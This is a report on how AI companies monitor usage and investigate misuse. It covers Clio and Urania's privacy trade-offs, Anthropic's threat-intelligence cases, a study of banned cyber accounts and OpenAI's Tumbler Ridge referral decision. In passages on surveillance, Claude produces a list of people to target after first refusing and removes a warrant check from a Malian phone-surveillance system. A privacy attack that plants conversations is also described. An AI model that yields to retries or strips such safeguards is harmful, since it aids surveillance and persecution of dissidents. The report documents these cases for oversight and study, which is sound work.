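Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that only one includes Marta's. A method M that involves some randomness is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E, and whichever of the two sets is called x,

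Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, including Marta's conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from that allowance, so a reader of the results learns almost nothing about whether her conversation was included. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the guarantee gives little protection.

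Urania enforces the limit by adding random noise. It calculates cluster centres with a noisy form of k-means and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Only the most frequent keywords go to the model that writes the description. Because that model does not receive the conversations, the guarantee holds even if it fails to follow its privacy instructions.

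Urania's privacy protection makes its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified imitation of Clio on the same public collection of chats, and measured how many of the imitation's topics Urania also found. Each ε value below is the sum of the amounts they assigned to clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
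| No noise | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 16 | 0.723 |
| Low | 13 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 7 | 0.271 |
| High | 4 | 0.078 |

At the setting that preserved most topics, the formal guarantee allows a factor of nearly nine million, so it guarantees almost nothing. Even the strictest setting allows a factor of about 55, and it lost more than nine-tenths of the topics. Urania's descriptions were also vaguer than those from the imitation of Clio. For a chat in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the imitation's heading was about Russian language support, while Urania's was about AI applications and open-source technology. A language model comparing the two sets of descriptions chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the lost detail more than the model did.

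This trade-off is a problem for detecting misuse. Liu and colleagues could not establish which topics disappeared, but a method that skips small clusters is likely to lose rare topics such as misuse. Differential privacy is better suited to publishing statistics than to finding offenders, which requires identifying particular accounts anyway.

Liu and colleagues also ran a simple leak test, in which a detector tried to tell from the descriptions whether one sensitive medical chat was among 100 conversations. The detector scored 0.58 against the imitation of Clio and 0.53 against Urania, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is small, and the test used casually written chats and did not involve a determined attacker. Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for somebody who has discussed the same illness in fifty chats.

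Google has since used Urania to study its own users' prompts about images, which often show users or their families (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, 2026). *SHIP* (2026) compares five differentially private systems and observes that earlier work mostly counts each attribute of a conversation separately. Such counts might give the share of chats about law and the share in Spanish, but not the share that are both.

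*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) ran a tougher leak test on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. The simulated attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant conversations in the data. The attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with nearly 100% precision. The three researchers conclude that only formal guarantees will be enough. One of them, Kairouz, also co-wrote the Urania paper.

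They told Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but commented on how feasible such an attack would be. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to the system. Anthropic also commissioned an outside audit of summaries it planned to publish. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

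The remaining disagreement is about planted conversations. Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, since the attacker would not know when the company was sampling or what it was asking, and the planted chats would have to get through random selection and human checks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers who take part in a study know its design, that they or their acquaintances could exploit it, and that the audit did not consider this. Anthropic's argument is plausible for most attackers, but it depends on the attack remaining difficult, while a formal guarantee would hold even if the attack became easy.

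### How Anthropic and OpenAI study usage now

Anthropic's first large study with Clio covered a million conversations from October 2024. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, teaching and learning more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Clio also found thousands of smaller topics, including dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints.

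Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, design their own studies. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations but received only cluster descriptions and counts. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations people gave Claude consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

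The pilot showed that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody may read the conversations being studied. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose text they could check. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a question was badly worded.

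The labels can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's instructions to the describing model slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic warns researchers that cluster labels "assume the worst" and cannot show how common a harm is. To measure that, it recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using clusters only to learn what each category contains.

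Some clusters in the pilot described violations of Anthropic's rules. The company passed the aggregated results to its Safeguards team, which handles misuse, and shared most of them with the researchers. It withheld from the researchers any results that described how users had bypassed its protections. These covered less than 5% of the clusters and conversations in each study.

OpenAI mainly counts messages in fixed categories. It first removes personal details from the text, and classifiers then sort the messages without any researcher reading them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used this kind of method in *How People Use ChatGPT* to study ChatGPT from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults used it. They reported results only for groups of at least 100 users. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT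 Use*, they found that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to perform a task, and 11% were expressive.

OpenAI now updates such figures regularly in a series called Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only from accounts that individuals manage. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports from these data that practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1%, and that coding help had fallen to 4.6%. In October 2026, OpenAI also released figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026).

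Fixed categories make it easier to follow a trend over two years because, unlike Clio's clusters, they do not change with every run. But a classifier limited to fixed categories cannot reveal a kind of misuse that nobody thought to list. The spam network, for example, was discovered because Clio formed a cluster that nobody had defined in advance.

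## Anthropic's misuse investigations: from suspicious account to published report

Clio can flag a suspicious group of accounts for Anthropic's staff, but somebody still has to find out who is behind them and decide what to do. The company's Threat Intelligence team does much of this work. It investigates threat actors, who are people or groups that deliberately use Claude for crime, espionage, deception or attack. The team publishes some of its cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released in September 2026, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

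Anthropic groups the cases into seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers without permission. The suspects range from state agencies to a single French-speaking activist. One was a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps, which used Claude to play invented people on them. Those characters chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

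### How an investigation proceeds

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in the report through its own detection systems or investigations, and the other two through tips. OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders on its platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

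Staff then look for other accounts that belong to the same people, which they can identify by shared internet infrastructure or an identical way of working. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh had 29 accounts. In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to a suspect, whatever the account had been used for. It linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing armed drones, and eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

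The next step is attribution, or working out who the users are and whom they work for. Sometimes users reveal this themselves, as when Iranian propagandists who had hidden their location from Anthropic named their institutions to Claude. In other cases, staff compare what they see with public records and state how confident they are in their conclusions. For example, they had low confidence in their judgement that a user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself.

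A social network usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic may see one while its organisers are still planning it, but can no longer see it after launch, so staff rely on public sources and other companies' data to learn what happened. They rated eight of the nine influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far such content spreads. The highest rating was four, for the Central African campaign, which a radio station broadcast daily. Most of the content drew little or no genuine interest.

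After a ban, Anthropic shares information with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to Anthropic. It told Apple and Google about the dating apps, and also told other AI companies whose models the studio had used. In many cases it also publishes indicators of compromise, such as web domains, internet addresses and account names, which other organisations can look for in their own records. It also uses what it has learned to improve its safeguards. For example, it recently added classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives.

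Anthropic does not reveal how many investigations it opened in total, how many found no misuse, how many accounts it banned or how many owners appealed. Without these totals, readers can't tell whether the published cases are most of what the team found or a small selection, or how often staff investigated somebody innocent. Anthropic also seldom says how long a suspect had used Claude before the ban.

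### A Russian espionage operation

Anthropic labels each suspect with the letters GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. GTG-20006 spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its targets included ministries, embassies, military bodies and makers of drone parts. The group used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and its members stepped in mainly to adjust the automation. It stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

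Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One member spoke Russian, and the group's targets suited Russian interests. That evidence supports the careful wording, but Anthropic put the case under the blunter heading "Russian espionage".

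In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft published its own description of one of the group's methods, which supports part of what Anthropic reported.

Deciding when to ban an account is also difficult, because an early ban protects victims but a later one gives investigators more time to find out who else is involved and whom to warn. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to GTG-20006, how long it watched the group or when it acted, so outsiders cannot judge whether it banned the group at the right time.

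Anthropic's main concern about the case is speed. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, and automation may take that time away. Anthropic says this is true "at least in theory". That caution is justified, because Anthropic does not compare the group's speed before and after it had AI.

### Surveillance of dissidents

GTG-14021 was a cluster of accounts that Anthropic linked to local police and state security bodies in China. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A student at a police academy used it to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean questioning them or watching their movements. A state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and asked it for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in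 Vancouver.

Many of the individual tasks were ordinary, such as summarising news and public posts, which companies and embassies also pay people to do. Anthropic had to decide when such work becomes surveillance, which under its usage policy depends on purpose and consent. The policy prohibits profiling people without their consent and using Claude to violate their civil liberties. The purpose was unusually clear in this case because the bureau had written a manual with instructions for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the Chinese state.

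Claude's refusals did not stop the work. Claude declined to write one report for the student, but produced the list of ten people after the student tried again. In another operation, Claude complied over many sessions, and no other safeguard intervened. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had performed unevenly, banned the accounts, and said it was using the findings in training and new safeguards.

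A ban can also come too late. In Mali, one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a system called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

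Lakana 360 runs on its owner's computers with AI models stored there and doesn't need Claude, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the surveillance. Once such a system is running, publishing its name and purpose may be the most useful thing an AI company can still do. In this case, it at least lets people in Mali learn that the system exists.

### Biological research with an uncertain purpose

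The same biological research can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraine. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could serve either purpose. It withholds the names of their institutions and countries, and says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

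In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, although similar work can also improve vaccines. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. This combination worried staff enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

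Anthropic's investigators discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator returned within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

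Two other cases show more clearly how hard it is to judge research, because the classifier let most of the work through. In each case, a researcher in a state-supported programme studied toxins by computer, largely with medical aims. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to assess an expert's work on new compounds. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain substances vague in progress reports, which might have been concealment or ordinary caution about unpublished work.

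Anthropic never established which it was. It banned the accounts under its Supported Regions Policy, which bars customers in certain countries, so it didn't have to prove anything about the research. This is a crude test, because a scientist doing identical work in a permitted country might have kept their account, while one with a harmless project in a barred country would lose theirs. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

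What scientists say about their own aims can still be unreliable. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed that their work was basic science or defensive. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users.

Checking users' identities and employers would probably stop many impostors, and it would let known researchers do work that a classifier might otherwise block. But these checks would not have revealed the purpose of Biopreparat, whose scientists had real credentials and real laboratories.

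### The study of 832 banned accounts

A selection of notable cases cannot show a trend. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes a broader view of one kind of misuse, examining 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the 832 are neither all the accounts banned for that reason nor a random sample.

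They wrote a summary of each account's activity, picked out the techniques it described and matched each one to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user was, how much Claude contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or possible impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added the factors together instead, because a case can deserve attention even if one is missing. For example, a novice who creates a dangerous program by accident has no bad intent, but Anthropic would still want to know about the case. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

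Most of the users wanted help with preparation. About 560 of them, or 67%, used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scoring method gives such activity a high weight, which may explain part of the gap.

Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques predicted the risk score well. Their correlations with it were 0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers removed the skill component from the score before calculating the correlation for skill. A suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had Claude carry out long sequences of steps with little human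 direction.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Better detection alone could explain the whole rise in the higher-risk share of banned accounts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic bans 200 low-risk attackers and 100 higher-risk ones, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it again bans 200 low-risk attackers, but better classifiers help it catch 250 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share of bans rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed.

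Counts of banned accounts cannot show how common misuse is. To calculate a rate, Anthropic would need to know how many attackers it missed and how many people used Claude in total. The data on the 832 accounts include neither number, and they exclude banned users whose activity was too sparse to analyse.

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. This is sensible, but it means a later sample will probably contain more high-risk accounts even if attackers behave as before. The company also blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive. Security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack can apply to a verification programme.

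### OpenAI's and Google's findings

Other developers publish similar reports, but they cover different things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) presents seven cases, mainly scams and covert influence operations. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) covers misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and of other companies' tools. An edition from May shows that Google also draws on the work of Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins, so it can learn from the victims of attacks as well as from the users of its model.

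| Source | What it counts or describes | What AI adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Selected cases of Claude misuse in seven areas | One person can do work that used to need a team |
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | Techniques and risk scores for 832 banned accounts | More help with the riskiest stages of an attack |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Seven cases involving ChatGPT | Help with writing, translation and office work, but not the decisive factor in reaching people |
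| Google, November 2026 | Attackers' use of Gemini and other tools | Automated attacks have crossed "a significant threshold" |

OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the use of AI. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

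Google's assessment became more serious during 2026. In February it wrote of "productivity gains" for attackers. By September it was reporting that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly used AI to automate and scale up their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no fix yet) in August 2026, compared with about eight a month a year earlier. That figure covers attacks in general, so it doesn't establish how much of the increase AI caused.

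The three companies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic and Google see large gains in hacking, where AI can do much of the skilled work. OpenAI sees smaller gains in scams and propaganda, where success depends on reaching people and winning their trust. Most of the influence campaigns in Anthropic's cases failed to find an audience, which supports OpenAI's view. Anthropic also found that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique, and says AI has made familiar attacks cheaper and faster.

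### How far outsiders can check the reports

Only Anthropic can see the conversations and account records behind its cases, and it chooses which cases to publish. A warning that Claude can replace a team of skilled engineers also makes the product look capable. The report recommends that customers buy access only through authorised channels, accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying Claude, and presents Anthropic's newest models as the hardest to misuse. All of this may be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers and regulators believing it.

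However, some details do not help Anthropic promote itself. Anthropic admits that Claude helped build surveillance tools and that a banned operator returned within days. It also reports that Claude stayed in character on the dating apps even when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

Outsiders can also confirm some of the evidence. A company that finds one of the published internet addresses in its records can investigate its own systems. Microsoft had already described a method that GTG-20006 used. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African network, and the FBI issued a public alert about one of the scams in OpenAI's report. However, OpenAI cautions that its evidence of scammers' earnings comes mainly from the scammers, whose claims it cannot verify.

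Such evidence can establish that an attack or a fake website existed, but not how much Claude contributed. Judging that would require the conversations and some idea of what the attacker could have done without Claude. The biological cases are even harder to check because Anthropic withheld the names. It had good reason to, since the scientists may be innocent, but nobody outside the company can test its suspicions or speak up for the people it banned. Anthropic has let outside specialists audit summaries that Clio produced. A similar audit of a few investigations could test its claims without making the conversations public.

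## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: when to tell the police

Most of Anthropic's published investigations ended with a ban, after which the company decided whom else to tell. OpenAI faced the same decision in June 2025, when it banned the account of a ChatGPT user whose conversations involved gun violence. It did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada.

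A developer makes a referral when it reports a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. Victims, their families and the provincial government are now asking a US court to decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to make one.

### From the ban to the lawsuits

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the 2025 decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the policy but "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for a referral.

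The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, later had a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but discovered this account only when her name became public after the shooting.

Van Rootselaar was 18 on the day of the attack. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. She also wounded more than two dozen people, according to CBS News in *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026).

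After the press reported the earlier ban, Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. He complained afterwards that they had brought no substantial new safety protocols. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds of the automated systems. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge: "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement."

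Victims and bereaved families filed the first seven lawsuits days after that apology, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product (Brumfiel, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, backed them and said that OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

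British Columbia itself sued OpenAI on 21 September. The province wants to recover the public money it spent after the attack, and it wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that suggest violence, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column by the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) about the ban and the missing report.

By then OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It also tried to keep the shooter's conversations secret, citing privacy, the police investigation and a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. The judge, Jacqueline Corley, noted that neither the police nor any other authority in British Columbia had asked for secrecy. On 3 December she allowed most of the material to become public.

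On 8 December Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, filed an amended complaint with new claims about OpenAI's internal review. The court will hear OpenAI's request to dismiss on 11 February 2027 and has not ruled on liability, according to EconoTimes in *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

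Both sides agree that OpenAI banned the shooter's account and did not tell the police before the shooting, but they disagree about almost everything that happened inside the company between when the account was flagged and when OpenAI decided not to report it.

| Matter | OpenAI admits | Plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's denial or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review in June 2025 | It banned the account and did not tell the police | Investigators found a credible threat and urged a referral | It saw no credible and imminent planning |
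| Who decided | The decision was the company's | Leaders overruled the investigators | Altman and the public affairs chief took no part |
| The reason | The case fell below its threshold | Leaders wanted to protect OpenAI's reputation and value | Public relations and politics played no role |
| The second account | It found the account only after the shooting | OpenAI failed to stop her returning | It had a detection system and is strengthening it |
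| ChatGPT's answers | The user had violent conversations | ChatGPT reinforced her violent thoughts | ChatGPT often refused and recommended help |

The most serious disputed claim comes from the plaintiffs, who say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, and that the team's superiors stopped it. In September the plaintiffs blamed the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, for blocking the referral. They made that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. The amended complaint adds that the company rejected the recommendation twice.

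Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. OpenAI's December motion also denies that Altman took part. These denials concern who decided and why, not whether any investigator recommended a referral. O'Leary's account of the company's conclusion could be accurate even if some staff had argued for the opposite conclusion.

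The answer affects what OpenAI should change. If managers overruled trained investigators, the company could let investigators refer cases to the police without a manager's approval. If the investigators themselves saw no imminent threat, that reform would have made no difference, and the problem was the threshold for referral or how they applied it.

Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Brumfiel that the company's silence did not surprise him. Marple did not take part in this decision, and his remarks reflect how the company looked to one former employee a year earlier.

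OpenAI also defends how ChatGPT responded to the user. By the company's count, ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the user's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also counts more than 10,000 messages that mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, but its own totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous prompts ChatGPT answered.

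The 1,800 refusals of one person's requests may also point to a failure in OpenAI's monitoring. A refusal is a sign of possible misuse, and if a large share of them came from the second account, OpenAI's systems had ample reason to flag that account for review before February.

### How OpenAI decides whether to refer a user

OpenAI published an outline of its process on 28 April 2026, in *Our commitment to community safety*. It has four stages:

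1. Automated systems examine what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.
2. Human reviewers weigh each flag against the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, act on a breach of the rules or pass the case on.
3. Investigators assess a small number of potentially serious cases against structured criteria for risk. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult ones.
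4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The threshold for banning a user is much lower than for referring them to the police, because staff can ban someone for breaking the rules on violence without deciding whether an attack is likely. OpenAI says it handled the account this way in June 2025. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral, although a police visit can harm a person far more than losing access to a chatbot.

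OpenAI has barely changed the wording of its threshold for telling the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) quotes the earlier standard as "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the April version still requires an imminent and credible risk. But the evidence that can meet the threshold has changed, because OpenAI now accepts that a user may be dangerous without having discussed a target, a weapon or a date.

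A user might write for weeks about wanting to hurt people but never mention where or when. In 2025, a reviewer looking for imminent planning might have found none and banned the user without recommending a referral to the police. Under the newer criteria, the reviewer could consider the whole pattern and recommend one. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

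That admission makes the date of the change important. O'Leary said only that the work with outside experts took place "several months ago". Global News asked when the new criteria took effect, and OpenAI did not answer. If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, OpenAI had records of a banned user who met them, but nobody had looked at the case again.

Solomon said that Altman had agreed to review earlier flagged cases under the new standard and pass any that met it to the RCMP. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. According to The Logic, Solomon also said Altman had told him the reassessments were already under way. Companies should routinely review old cases when they change their threshold for telling the police, since the people in those cases may still be dangerous and staff have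 already gathered the evidence.

Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to assess the new protocols. Outsiders otherwise have little information for judging them. OpenAI calls its criteria structured and flexible, but neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post lists them.

### Why most alarms are false

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold further. Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows why that is costly.

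Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users and 100 of them are planning violence. The base rate, or the share of users planning violence, is one in 10 million. A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 1,000,000 harmless people, or about 11,000 false alarms for every planner caught.

Staff then review all the flags. Suppose that they are very good at it, and keep 90% of the true flags and only 0.1% of the false ones. They would refer 81 planners and about 1,000 harmless people. The precision, meaning the share of referred people who really are planning violence, is

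81 ÷ (81 + 1,000) = 7.5%

Harmless users so heavily outnumber planners that about 12 of every 13 people the company reports to the police would be harmless. The company would still miss 19 of the 100 planners.

The company can raise or lower its threshold. In the table, each pair of percentages gives the share of true flags and the share of false flags that reviewers keep.

| Setting | Flags to review | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Precision |
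|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review (50%, 0.01%) | 1 million | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| The example above (90%, 0.1%) | 1 million | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Looser review (99%, 1%) | 1 million | 89 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Looser review and a classifier that catches 99% but wrongly flags 1% | 10 million | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Compared with the original example, looser review would find eight more planners but send the police the names of 9,000 more harmless people, or over 1,100 for each additional planner. Strict review would report 900 fewer harmless people but miss 36 more planners. Making the classifier more sensitive as well would require staff to read the conversations of 10 million people, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong.

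Whether a precision of 7.5% is acceptable depends partly on what the police do with a referral. Given how terrible a mass shooting is, it might justify a records check or a quiet conversation with a trained officer, but it would be a very poor basis for an armed raid.

In real cases, many people who describe violent plans never act on them, and some attackers decide only later, so "planning violence" isn't a fixed property that a classifier could detect perfectly. Referring someone to the police also doesn't guarantee that they will stop the attack. Both complications make a lower threshold look somewhat worse than it does in the table.

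A company can judge flags more accurately by improving its evidence instead of moving its threshold. For example, knowing that a user has already lost one account for violent content could help reviewers keep more true flags without keeping more false ones. That makes OpenAI's failure to connect the two accounts especially serious.

### The measures of October 2026

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that little can be concluded from the figure. OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The number may have risen sharply after Tumbler Ridge, but the public can't tell without an earlier figure for comparison.

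OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

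His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because a threatening sentence can read differently in a story that the chatbot was helping to write. Judging by the dates, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. The referral may well have protected a child, but no court has yet tested the accusation.

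The same announcement included limits on ChatGPT's answers about past mass attacks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all users will get less detail, whatever their age or reason for asking, even when the facts are available elsewhere. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask about the effects on victims and about warning signs.

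This will inconvenience some historians, journalists and people who work on prevention. The gain is modest, since a determined user can find much of the material elsewhere, but ChatGPT would no longer keep talking with a fixated person as they explore the subject. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat that shows signs of such a fixation on violence. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

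Under tighter limits for teenagers, ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests a violent purpose. The limits depend on OpenAI's system for estimating which users are under 18. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account over violence, and it is working on similar alerts for paused accounts. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18 when she attacked, so by then the rules for under-18s would not have applied to her.

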